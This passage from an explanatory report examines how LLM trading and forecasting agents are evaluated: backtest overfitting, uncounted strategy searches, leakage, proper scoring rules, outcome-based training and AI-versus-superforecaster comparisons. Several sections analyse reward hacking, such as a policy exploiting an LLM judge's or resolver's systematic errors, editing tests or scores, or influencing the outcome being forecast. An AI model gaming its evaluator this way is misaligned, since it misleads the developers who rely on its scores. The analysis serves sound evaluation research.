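The simpler alternative is a hold-out, which is data the researcher sets aside for a final check. Bailey and colleagues object that researchers usually know how markets behaved in that period, even if they don't use the data. A hold-out can also be too short to be conclusive. Bailey and colleagues cite advice to use one only with at least 1,000 observations, which would take about 20 years for a strategy that trades weekly. A researcher who checks one strategy after another on the same hold-out is also using it to search for a strategy.

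The PBO compares strategies only with each other, so a low PBO doesn't mean the winner makes money. If most candidates lose a lot and the winner loses a little, the winner stays above the median and the PBO is low. For the same reason, a developer could lower the PBO by adding bad strategies to the comparison.

### Searches that nobody counts

LLM agents make both problems worse because they can invent, test and discard strategies with little effort. Gencay points out that an agent working in a loop may run dozens of backtests before its operator sees any results.

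The agents also have many settings. Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems*, list six, which are the number of agents, the rounds of debate between them, the depth of memory, the sampling temperature, the prompt templates and the test window. With three options for each, a developer has 729 combinations. If all of them were worthless and independent, the best would have an expected Sharpe ratio of about 3.2 in a one-year backtest. Real combinations overlap a lot, so the figure would be lower, but published studies rarely give enough information to estimate it.

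None of the 18 studies that Xu and colleagues reviewed corrected its results for the number of strategies tried, or calculated a deflated Sharpe ratio or a PBO. FinMem, a trading agent, used the risk setting that had earned the highest return during the test itself. Its developers ran the agent five times and applied a significance test, but repeated runs show how much the model's sampling varies and don't correct for choosing the setting on the test data. Outsiders can't make the correction themselves, because tables of average returns don't show what else the developers tried.

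Eight of the ten studies that used real market prices and gave complete dates had no continuous test as long as a year, so the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio was above 1 even before any selection. Xu and colleagues chose the 18 studies to cover different designs, so these counts don't show how common the omissions are in the field.

### A search that recorded every trial

Gencay, an independent researcher, built a system in August 2026 that counts trials automatically. An LLM agent assembles each strategy from a fixed menu of indicators and trading rules, none of which can use future prices. The system tests every valid strategy on one period, subtracts trading costs and records the result. The agent never sees the later period that Gencay keeps for the final check.

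In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 proposed 100 strategies for trading the shares of 453 large US companies. Its best strategy was to buy shares that had recently done badly and bet against those that had done well, taking trading volume into account. This strategy got the DSR of 0.86 in the example above.

| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, 2017–2021 | Sharpe ratio, 2022–2025 | Return, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
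| Agent's best strategy | 1.69 | 0.18 | +4.7% |
| Holding the shares in equal amounts | 1.15 | 0.60 | +40.8% |
| Holding an S&P 500 fund | 0.98 | 0.67 | +51.5% |
| Random holdings | 0.06 | −0.09 | −1.0% |

The DSR correctly indicated that the evidence was weak, but the PBO did not. The PBO was only 1% because most other candidates lost money, so the winner kept its rank even after its profits had almost disappeared.

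Gencay repeated the search with Claude Sonnet 5, whose best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.44 in the first period and lost 29% in the second. Five shorter searches with GPT-4.1 all ended with similar strategies, which bought shares after jumps in volatility and made between 26% and 33% in the second period. But their DSRs were between 0.15 and 0.29, and holding the shares would have made more. Their similarity is weak evidence of skill, because a model given the same data and hints tends to produce similar strategies.

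He then tested strategies on 39 funds covering shares, bonds, gold and other assets, using 2007 to 2016 for the search and 2017 to 2025 for the final check. This time the PBO was a useful warning. It was 80% before the final check, in which the agent's best strategy lost 21%. The two strategies that passed Gencay's standard were holding an S&P 500 fund and holding all 39 funds in equal amounts. The standard requires the 95% interval for the Sharpe ratio in the final period to exclude zero. No agent found a strategy that passed in any experiment.

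That doesn't prove the agents found nothing, because the standard is hard to meet. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about 11 years of new data before its measured ratio is likely to be two standard errors above zero. In the first experiment, the final period lasted only four years, so even the ratio of 0.60 from holding the shares was just 1.2 standard errors above zero. In the second, a well-known trend-following rule made 55% over nine years and still failed. Random holdings made 23% over the same period, which is why Gencay doesn't accept a profit on new data as sufficient evidence of skill.

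Committing to a single strategy in advance doesn't guarantee success either. Gencay tested a gold-trading system he had written before the study. It made 34% in the first period and lost 13% in the second, while gold rose 257%. He counted it as one trial, which is right only if he hadn't tried other versions on the same years when he designed it.

Counting trials also doesn't detect leaks. As a test, Gencay planted a strategy that used the next day's returns. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the first period and 51.5 in the second, and its DSR was 1.00. The DSR corrects for luck, but these results came from a leak. A developer therefore needs to count trials and run the leakage checks described in the previous section.

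### Published strategies, tested again

Researchers can also check for overfitting by running a published strategy on more data. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this with FINSABER, a framework for testing LLM trading strategies over two decades and more than a hundred shares and funds. (This Li is not the first author of *Profit Mirage*.) According to Gencay's summary, the published advantages shrank substantially over the longer period and wider range of investments.

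In a case Nguyen and Pham describe, FinMem reported a 23% gain from trading Microsoft shares. FINSABER used a slightly different period, charged trading costs and got a 22% loss. The Sharpe ratio fell from 1.4 to −1.24.

Nguyen and Pham regard a reversal like this as consistent with overfitting. It could also be bad luck, or partly the effect of the costs, since the re-test changed both the costs and the dates. The two tests lasted about six and eight months. Over periods that short, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is between 1.2 and 1.4, so neither the original gain nor the later result is good evidence of whether FinMem can trade.

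FINSABER's long test period has the opposite weakness to a short one. Wang, who developed the trading benchmark with 2020, 2022 and 2026 data, points out that the models were trained on text about the two decades FINSABER covers. Memory of those years should have helped the strategies, though, so it can't explain why they did worse.

### Skill or a rising market?

A strategy can also make money by holding shares while the market rises. Nguyen and Pham give the example of TradingAgents, a system of cooperating agents. Its developers reported Sharpe ratios between 5.60 and 8.21 over three months in early 2024, when the Apple, Alphabet and Amazon shares it traded were rallying.

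Analysts split a return into the part explained by market exposure and the remainder, called alpha, which might come from skill. Market exposure, called beta, is how much a portfolio tends to move when the market moves by 1%. Suppose an agent keeps half its money in shares and half in cash that earns nothing, so its beta is about 0.5. If the market rises 12% and the agent makes 7%, its beta explains 6 percentage points of the return, and the remaining point is alpha. If the market falls 12%, the same agent would lose about 6% and appear to have been cautious.

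Wang's benchmark, from November 2026, applies this method to 91 runs of six models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. It adjusts for exposure to small companies, growth companies and recent winners as well as the market, since a portfolio can earn money from any of these without good stock picking. In the median run, exposure accounted for 78% of the return. No run had a statistically significant alpha, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%.

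The individual trades looked no better. Wang compared each one with the same trade in a random company from the same sector on the same day. On average, a run's average trade beat 54% of these random versions, compared with the 50% expected with no skill. The shares the agents sold beat the S&P 500 fund by 0.32% over the next five days. In 2020 the agents had 69% of their money in shares at the market's February peak and 14% at its March low.

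These results are better evidence against large skill than against small skill. A single run's alpha has a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points a year, so an agent would need to beat the return explained by its exposures by about 14 points a year for its alpha to be distinguishable from zero. The average over all the runs is more precise and makes even a modest positive alpha unlikely for this group. But the group contained small and mid-size models that all used the same prompt, which specified no trading style. A stronger model or a better-designed agent might do better.

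Wang also reports that a simple trend-following rule earned more than every agent, gaining 19.0% in 2026 and 67.4% in 2020. But it was one of five textbook rules in the benchmark, and another lost 6.5% in 2026, so singling it out afterwards is also selection on a small scale. The choice of companies also made everyone's 2020 results look better. The list contains 56 companies that are large today, and holding all of them would have made 40.1% that year, compared with 17.2% for the S&P 500 fund.

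### When a reused test set stays reliable

The same problem arises whenever developers repeatedly reuse one test set. Suppose someone submits 100 sets of random answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The best set will get about 54% right. They can raise the score to about 60% by reversing every answer in the sets that scored below half, then taking the majority answer to each question. On new questions, either method would get about 50%.

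Blum and Hardt described an attack of this kind in *The Ladder* (2015) and proposed a leaderboard that resists it. Their leaderboard shows a contestant a new score only if that score beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise, it shows the previous best again. Random answers rarely improve the score by that much, so the contestant learns almost nothing about which of them happened to do well.

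*The Reusable Holdout* (2015), by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, has a similar aim. The researcher can use the test data only through a program, which compares each result on the training data with the result on the test data. If the two are close, the program returns only the training result. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the test result with random noise added and uses up part of a fixed budget. This lets the researcher ask many more questions before the test set becomes unreliable.

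In practice, contestants have overfitted less than this theory allows. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues studied more than a hundred Kaggle contests. Contestants submit predictions repeatedly and see their scores on a public test set, while a private set that they can't query decides the final ranking. If contestants had overfitted the public set, their scores should have dropped on the private one, but the researchers found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

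The size of the test set probably explains much of the difference from finance. With 10,000 questions and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 0.4 percentage points, so the best of 1,000 equally good and independent models would gain only about 1.3 points by luck. Models in one contest also tend to make similar mistakes, which reduces the gain further. A five-year backtest is far noisier, because the standard error of its Sharpe ratio is 0.45, nearly half the ratio that the S&P 500 fund had over the five years to 2021. Kaggle contestants also had a reason not to fit their models to chance patterns in the public set, because the private set decided who won.

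A developer who lets an agent rewrite a prompt 100 times and keeps the version that scores best on 100 questions is closer to the trader's position. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 4 points, and the winner's score could be up to about 10 points too high. The leaderboard and the reusable holdout wouldn't help much, because the leaderboard's margin or the holdout's noise would have to be large enough to hide most real improvements too.

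A forecasting backtest with hundreds of questions can be as noisy as a small one if many of the answers depend on a single event, such as the 2024 election in an example from Paleka and colleagues.

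## What does scoring on future outcomes take away from the system?

Suppose a policy writes a report in May on whether a central bank will cut interest rates in June, and a reference-free judge grades it the same day. The judge has no more information about June than the policy does, so its grade depends largely on how convincing the report looks, which the policy controls. If the developer instead waits for the bank's decision and scores only the probability in the report, a confident tone or tidy layout doesn't affect the score.

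*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) bases its training method on the difference between a judge's score and an outcome. A judge re-evaluates information that the predictor already had, so the judge's biases can pass into the reward, whereas an outcome adds information that neither of them had.

A score based on new information can still be exploited. The judge that passed short headings as answers had the correct answer every time, but it also read the policy's text. In *Future-as-Label*, the resolver decides whether the event happened without seeing the forecast, so nothing the policy writes reaches it. A formula then compares the forecast with the outcome.

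The formula can score only a number, so sound reasoning gets no credit unless it improves the forecast. The method doesn't work for writing that makes no predictions, such as a story or a letter of condolence.

### Which routes close

The first section described four routes to an undeserved score. The table shows which of them remain open under each kind of scoring.

| Route | LLM judge | Backtest | Prospective scoring |
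|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering the evaluator's errors | Open, because the judge reads the policy's text | Mostly closed if a formula scores a number, open if a model reads the answer | Same as for a backtest |
| Seeing the answer in advance | Open if the training data include the test | Open through memory, search results and the wording of questions | Closed if the system commits to its answer before anyone can know the outcome |
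| Getting lucky over many tries | Open, though a large test set limits it | Open, because a developer can rerun the same past without limit | Narrower, because every try has to be entered before the event |
| Influencing the outcome or the record | Open if the system can edit tests or scores | Past events are safe, but the files that describe them may not be | Open, and the event itself may now be within reach |

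Prospective scoring fully closes only one of the four. If a hundred worthless forecasters enter a live contest, one of them still finishes first.

The first row is marked "mostly closed" because a policy can still exploit a resolver's systematic mistakes. Suppose a resolver regularly misses events in countries with little English-language news and records them as not having happened. A policy can then raise its score by giving low probabilities for those countries, even though its forecasts get worse. Turtel and colleagues argue that a resolver's mistakes add noise to the reward without giving the policy any influence over it, but this is true only of random mistakes.

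### Why honest probabilities score best

A forecaster could still try to improve its score by exaggerating or hedging. Proper scoring rules remove that incentive. Let *q* be the probability that the forecaster believes and *p* the probability it reports. It expects the event to happen with probability *q*, which gives a Brier score of (1 − p)², and not to happen with probability 1 − q, which gives p². Its expected score is

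q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't contain *p*, so the forecaster can't change it by reporting something different. The term (*p* − *q*)² is zero if the report equals the belief and positive otherwise. Since lower Brier scores are better, the forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes.

The logarithmic score is ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, and higher is better. The expected score is

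q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

Its slope with respect to *p* is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is positive when *p* is below *q* and negative when *p* is above it, so the maximum is again at p = q.

The table shows what a forecaster who believes 0.7 can expect from three different reports.

| Report | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) |
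|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | −0.76 |

Hedging and exaggerating by the same amount cost the same under the Brier score, while the log score punishes exaggeration more.

Some natural-looking scores don't have this property. Suppose a forecaster that reported probability *p* earned *p* points when the event happened and 1 − *p* when it didn't. If it believed the probability was 0.7, its expected score would be 0.3 + 0.4*p*. It would score best on average by reporting 1, a claim of certainty.

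A proper score also rewards research. Suppose a forecaster believes every event of some kind has a probability of 0.7, but further reading would show that half have a probability of 0.95 and half 0.45. If the forecaster reports honestly, doing that reading improves its expected Brier score from 0.21 to about 0.15. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formalises this by splitting a forecaster's shortfall into two parts. The information gap is the loss from not finding all the available evidence, and the reporting gap is the loss from reporting a different probability from the one supported by the evidence it found.

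The derivation keeps *q* fixed while *p* varies, so it assumes that the report does not affect the event. If depositors read a forecast that their bank will fail and withdraw their money, *q* rises with *p*, and honest reporting may no longer give the best score. A later section covers such cases. The derivation also considers only the average score, so it does not cover a contest that rewards only first place, which can favour gambling, as in the biased-coin example from Paleka and colleagues.

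### How training can undo the incentive

On a single event, an exaggerated forecast usually scores better than an honest one. If a forecaster correctly believes an event has a probability of 0.7, reporting 0.9 scores better than reporting 0.7 whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. The honest report does better on average only because the exaggerated one is worse by 0.32 when the event doesn't happen and better by just 0.08 when it does.

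Standard GRPO discards this difference in size because it subtracts the average reward from each reward and then divides by the standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, a policy gives two answers, 0.7 and 0.9, and the reward is the negative Brier score. If the event happens, the rewards are −0.09 and −0.01, with an average of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.04, so the 0.9 answer gets +1. If the event doesn't happen, the rewards are −0.49 and −0.81, and the 0.9 answer gets −1. Over many such events, the 0.9 answer averages 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so training makes this exaggerated answer more likely. Without the division, it would get +0.04 or −0.16, an average of −0.02, and training would favour the 0.7 answer.

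Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this effect in an experiment with known probabilities. They created 10,000 questions in 20 categories, gave each category its own probability of a yes, and trained a minimal model to choose a number from 0.01 to 0.99, with the log score as reward. Standard GRPO drove the model to 0.01 for every category below one half and to 0.99 for every category above it. The expected calibration error, the average gap between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happened, was 0.24 with standard GRPO and 0.002 without the division.

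They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. Accuracy was nearly the same (67% and 68%), because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls. A developer who monitored only accuracy would miss the problem.

*AlphaBet* extends the analysis to questions with several possible answers. For these questions, the division can also flatten the forecast or shift probability from one answer to another, although in the experiments it made forecasts too extreme. Most recent forecasting studies leave the division out.

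### Three meanings of "the future"

Researchers use the language of prediction for three different set-ups.

| Set-up | When the event happened | Can the model remember it? | Can the developer try again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked replay of the past | Before the model's training cutoff | Yes | Yes |
| Questions resolved after the cutoff | After the cutoff, but before the test | Not if the cutoff date is right | Yes |
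| Truly prospective scoring | After the system answered | No | Only on new events |

A masked replay hides later documents from the model but can't remove what the model learned in training. Using questions that resolved after the training cutoff prevents that leak. The other leaks described in the section on backtests can still occur, because the outcome is already available to the search engine and to the person who selects the questions.

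The same question can belong to different set-ups, depending on how it is used. FutureX, a benchmark of events that have not yet happened, is prospective when a system answers on time. *AlphaBet* replays FutureX questions using archived news, so there they count as questions resolved after the cutoff.

Systems can also be trained on future outcomes. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes an environment that collects news of coming events from public sources, turns it into questions, and asks an agent for the probability that each event will happen. It stores the answers and, at a scheduled time, tries to find out what happened. It calculates the reward only after this check, then uses it to update the agent.

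Most of the evidence on training with outcomes comes from questions that resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff but before the study. This lets researchers train on thousands of outcomes without waiting, and the reward still doesn't depend on how an answer reads. But these studies can't show that a system does well when nobody knows the answers yet.

### Training on 5,120 outcomes

In January 2026, *Future-as-Label* reported results for the language model Qwen3-32B. A program used news published up to a given date to generate yes-or-no questions about events due to resolve later. The model read only articles from before that date and gave a probability for each question. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then used later articles to decide what had happened. Turtel and colleagues discarded questions that it couldn't resolve with high confidence.

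The researchers trained the policy on 5,120 questions. For each question, the policy wrote four forecasts, and training made those with a better log score than the average of the four more likely. The table shows results on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus, none of which the researchers used in training.

| Model | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 |
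| Same model, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 |

After training, the model beat one seven times its size. On 500 further generated questions, its Brier score improved from 0.243 to 0.198. A forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25, so the untrained model was hardly better.

The model may have had some memory of these events. Turtel and colleagues state that every training event came after the model's knowledge cutoff, but *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen3 has no official cutoff. When Chandak, Goel and colleagues asked the models for a date, the most common answers were October 2023 and June 2024. The training forecasts in *Future-as-Label* are dated July 2024 to January 2025, and the test forecasts start in February 2025.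 The developer released the weights in April 2025, so some of the events may have been in the model's original training data. The model had the same memory before it was trained on forecasting, so memory alone can't explain the improvement, but that training could have taught the model to use its memory more.

The study also includes no policy trained against an LLM judge on the same questions, so it shows that rewards from outcomes can improve forecasts, but not how much better they work than a judge's rewards. All four authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, which sells tools for generating this kind of training data, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

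### Other training studies

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with some of the same authors, compared a trained model with a prediction market. The researchers started with a 14-billion-parameter model and trained it on 10,000 resolved questions from Polymarket. In a second round, they added about 100,000 generated questions. All 1,265 test questions had forecast dates after the last training question resolved.

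The best version, which combined seven forecasts per question, had a Brier score of 0.190. The untrained model scored 0.215 and OpenAI's o1, then a leading reasoning model, scored 0.202. Polymarket's prices were still much more accurate, at 0.151.

In a simulation where the trained model bet one share on every question, it made $52 on stakes of $433, and o1 made $39. Almost all of the trained model's profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%. The simulation used recorded prices, with one cent added for costs, so the result is itself a backtest and has the same weaknesses.

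The researchers trained the model on each question only once, in date order. On a second pass, the model would already have learned the outcomes, and they report that repeated passes caused severe overfitting. With standard GRPO, 39% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 8% when they left out the division by the standard deviation.

Some answers from the version without the division switched between English and Chinese or contained fragments of nonsense. The Brier score doesn't penalize this, because it depends only on the final number. For the larger training run, the researchers therefore added penalties for gibberish, non-English passages and failing to explain the forecast. The reward could also include a bonus for the quality of the explanation. These changes made the text more readable, but presentation could again affect the reward.

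Chandak and colleagues wanted questions with more than two possible answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025, because bad reasoning is right half the time on a yes-or-no question. They had a language model write about 745,000 questions from 248,000 news articles and had another model filter them, leaving about 52,000. More than 40% of the questions that reached the editing stage contained the answer. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting. After the researchers removed the leaked answers, training improved its forecasts, and with all the filters, 10,000 questions gave better results than 30,000.

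They had to adapt the Brier score to free-text answers. The model gives one answer and the probability *q* that it is right, and receives

1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right

−q² if it is wrong

This score rewards honest probabilities, but a model trained on it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. If the model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, giving that guess with 10% confidence earns only 0.01 points on average, while "Unknown" with zero confidence earns 0. Guessing adds so little reward that training teaches the model little about difficult questions. The researchers added one point for a correct answer, which raised the expected reward for the same guess to 0.11, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. Honest probabilities still earn the highest expected reward because the extra point doesn't depend on the reported confidence, *q*. Rewarding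 correct answers alone led to worse scores than a constant forecast of zero, because the reward no longer depended on whether the model's confidence was accurate.

The trained 8-billion-parameter model had a better Brier score than the much larger gpt-oss-120b on 302 questions from May to August 2025. That period begins after the release of the original weights, so the model could not have learned the outcomes in training. But free-text answers still need a judge to decide, for example, whether "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" and "Geoffrey Hinton" are the same person. A small Qwen model was the judge during training. It agreed with a second judge on about 97% of responses, and a manual check found at least 95% of the verdicts correct. These figures suggest that the judge is reliable on ordinary answers, but they don't measure how well it would grade answers from a policy that had learned to exploit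 it.

### What the models learned from outcomes

Of these studies, *AlphaBet* most clearly separates the model's release, the training events and the test events in time. It trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model released in July 2025, on 1,028 Polymarket events from August 2025 to February 2026, and tested it on events from March to May 2026. The agent searched an archive of dated news itself. It forecast most events on several dates, so one outcome could be used to score several forecasts, for a total of 3,965 forecasts.

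On 230 test events, the Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. These scores sum the errors over all possible answers to a question, so they aren't comparable with the scores above. Training on only one date per event gave a score of 0.668. The crowd's forecasts were still better than the trained model's.

The researchers then tested how much of the improvement came from better searching and how much from better use of the evidence. They saved the articles that the trained and untrained agents had found and gave each set to several models that couldn't search. The trained agent's articles improved these models' Brier scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better, and it still scored 0.035 better when neither had any articles. Much of what it learned was therefore how to assign sensible probabilities to questions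 in general. That is useful, but less so to someone who wants an agent that discovers things others have missed.

### Five scores with the same honest answer

Under every proper scoring rule, the best report is the true probability, but the rules differ in how much they penalize a given error. If the true probability is 50% and a forecaster says 54%, the expected loss in log score is about 0.003. If the true probability is 1% and the forecaster says 5%, the expected loss is about 0.025, almost eight times as much. Under the Brier score, the expected loss is 0.0016 for both errors.

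In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (August 2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues tested whether such differences matter in training. They trained gpt-oss-120b five times on the same 7,076 questions, changing only the scoring rule. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the forecast probability of the event. Of the two beta scores, Beta(2,8) emphasises low probabilities and Beta(8,8) emphasises those near 50%. The table shows results on 965 new questions. AUC measures how well the forecasts separate events that happened from those that didn't.

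| Training reward | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

Only 28.5% of the events happened, so a forecaster that answered 28.5% to every question would have scored 0.204. Beta(8,8) may have done worst because it puts little weight on low probabilities, which were appropriate for most of these questions.

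The small differences at the top of the table aren't reliable. When the researchers repeated the log and Brier training with three random seeds each, the average Brier scores were 0.165 and 0.166, and the average AUCs were identical. Log training still gave better calibration, at 0.043 compared with 0.066.

The repeats also supported a difference in the kind of error left by training with each score. The researchers used a statistical model to split the errors into bias (forecasts that are too high or too low overall), noise (variation unrelated to the outcome) and lack of information. Training with the log score left less bias and noise, while training with the Brier score produced forecasts with more information about the outcomes. The researchers suggest that less noisy forecasts may suit a user who acts directly on single forecasts, while more informative ones may be especially useful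 for ranking events or setting priorities. The error estimates depend on the statistical model, and the study covers one language model and one set of questions.

### Replacing outcomes with market prices

An outcome is also a noisy training signal, because a good forecast of 70% scores badly whenever the event doesn't happen. In the Oxford thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) measured this effect using school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75. Levy trained a small model on 512 of them, using either the correct answer as the target or a random target of 0 or 100. If the correct answer was 70, the random target had a 70% chance of being 100. The model trained on correct answers got about 75% right. The model trained on random targets averaged about 65%, slightly worse than one rewarded only for using the right format.

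When Levy trained models on the outcomes of real events, they learned to answer 50% to every question. He attributes this mainly to noise. He later added that he had used a version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation, which he thinks weakened the results. The successful studies used more questions, and most left out that division.

Levy had more success when he replaced outcomes with the current prices of 512 Polymarket markets. The predictions of a model with 1.5 billion parameters ended up closer to those prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. But market prices reflect people's judgement of information already available, so using them gives up the main advantage of waiting for an outcome. If the market price implies a 30% chance of an event and the policy predicts 60% on good evidence, the reward pushes the policy back towards 30%, whatever happens later.

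## What does waiting for real outcomes cost?

A developer who scores a model on future events instead of past ones has to wait weeks or months for a noisy result, and can't run the same test on the next model.

### How many questions a comparison needs

Because a single outcome reveals so little about a forecaster, a tester who wants to compare two of them gives both many questions, subtracts one Brier score from the other on each question and averages the differences. The 95% margin of error of that average is

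margin = 1.96 × s/√n

where *n* is the number of independent questions and *s* is the standard deviation of the differences.

Suppose one forecaster is better by 0.01 on average and *s* is 0.2. With 100 questions, the margin is 0.039, about four times the difference. It shrinks to 0.01 at about 1,500 questions, but even then the test would detect a true difference of 0.01 only about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five takes about 3,100 questions.

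A difference of 0.01 matters because it equals about eight months of progress in language models. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, a year of progress improved the models' Brier score by 0.015, from 0.117 to 0.102. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier comparisons with expert forecasters that used only 200 and about 100 questions. If *s* was also 0.2 in those comparisons, their margins of error were 0.028 and 0.039.

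Correlated questions raise the number further. Suppose the questions come in groups of ten about the same event, such as an election, and the differences within a group have a correlation of 0.2. The required number grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, to about 4,300.

A weak correlation across the whole test is worse. If every pair of questions has a correlation of 0.01, perhaps because they all depend on the same economy, the formula used earlier for the nine judges applies. The test never gives more information than 1/0.01 = 100 independent questions would, and its margin never falls below 0.039. Adding questions from the same months can't get past these limits, so the tester has to wait for other months.

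### AI systems against expert forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench gives AI systems a new round of 500 questions every two weeks. Half come from prediction markets and similar sites. A program generates the other half from databases of share prices, armed conflicts and other records. According to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), a reliable estimate takes about 50 days of predictions, so a new system joins the main leaderboard only after that period. A preliminary leaderboard ranks systems after about ten days, using only the database questions.

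In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared the leading systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked first, and its difference from the superforecasters had a p-value of 0.41. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. These values don't establish equal skill, because a test with too few questions would also miss a real difference.

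The comparison relies on a small, old set of human forecasts. The superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, and two years later only 57 of their 90 market questions had resolved. The current AI systems answered different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute is comparing improving AI systems with a two-year-old measure of human skill. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and has planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

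Metaculus compares bots and people on the same questions at nearly the same time. For its *FutureEval Spring Results*, ten professional forecasters and a team of ten bots answered 99 questions between January and April 2026. The professionals had three days for each question, and the bots, which couldn't see the professionals' forecasts, had the last hour and a half. Metaculus chose the bots by their results on other questions, so no bot could be selected because it got lucky on these 99.

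The score for each yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(b/h), where *b* and *h* are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what happened. A score of zero means they were equally accurate. If the bots give 79% to the actual outcome and the humans give 80%, the bots score about −1.25, which was their average in 2026.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
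| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The bots clearly improved in the last year, but the newest result doesn't show which team is better. Shrinking the margin of error to 1.25 would take about 830 questions, or more than eight such seasons. With almost the same number of questions, the interval is much narrower than it was a year earlier, probably because the two teams now give more similar forecasts. Nine of the ten professionals still individually outscored every bot.

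Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants, in September 2026, and that other AI systems came second and fifth. Finishing first among hundreds requires some luck, and the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions. The evidence from ForecastBench and Metaculus supports the claim that they equal top humans better than the claim that they beat them.

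### What a market question measures

ForecastBench gives forecasters the market's price from ten days before their answers are due, so a system can do fairly well by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts, calculates that copying would score 70.9 on the benchmark's 0–100 index. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6. The institute's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have scored higher by copying it.

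Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly worse than the price. None was significantly better after a correction for running 527 tests. Without that correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters both beat the price, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus considers the uncorrected tests fair because others had singled out these two before the analysis. This defence is weaker for Cassi's system, because the institute had singled it out for already being at the top of the leaderboard.

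### Live trading arenas

Trading arenas get a result every day, but daily returns are so noisy that two months of them reveal little. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) had 21 models each manage a portfolio of 15 US shares and cash for 50 trading days, from August to October 2025. Every model made money, with returns between 1.8% and 6.3%. The portfolios' volatility was typically about 10% a year, so over 50 days luck alone moves a return by about 4.5 percentage points, as much as the gap between the best and worst models. Differences between models are somewhat less noisy, because a rise in the market lifts them all. The main results include no passive portfolio, so they don't show whether any model did better than holding the shares.

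The same 21 models also bet on ten Polymarket questions, and 17 of them lost money. Their results in the two markets were almost uncorrelated. GPT-4.1 had the highest return on shares but lost 34% on Polymarket.

Agent Market Arena includes a passive comparison. In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) combined four agent designs with five language models and had each combination trade two stocks and two cryptocurrencies in August and September 2025.

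| Asset | Buying and holding | Best of 20 combinations on that asset | InvestorAgent with GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 46.9% | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| BioMarin | −6.9% | 23.7% | 3.8% |
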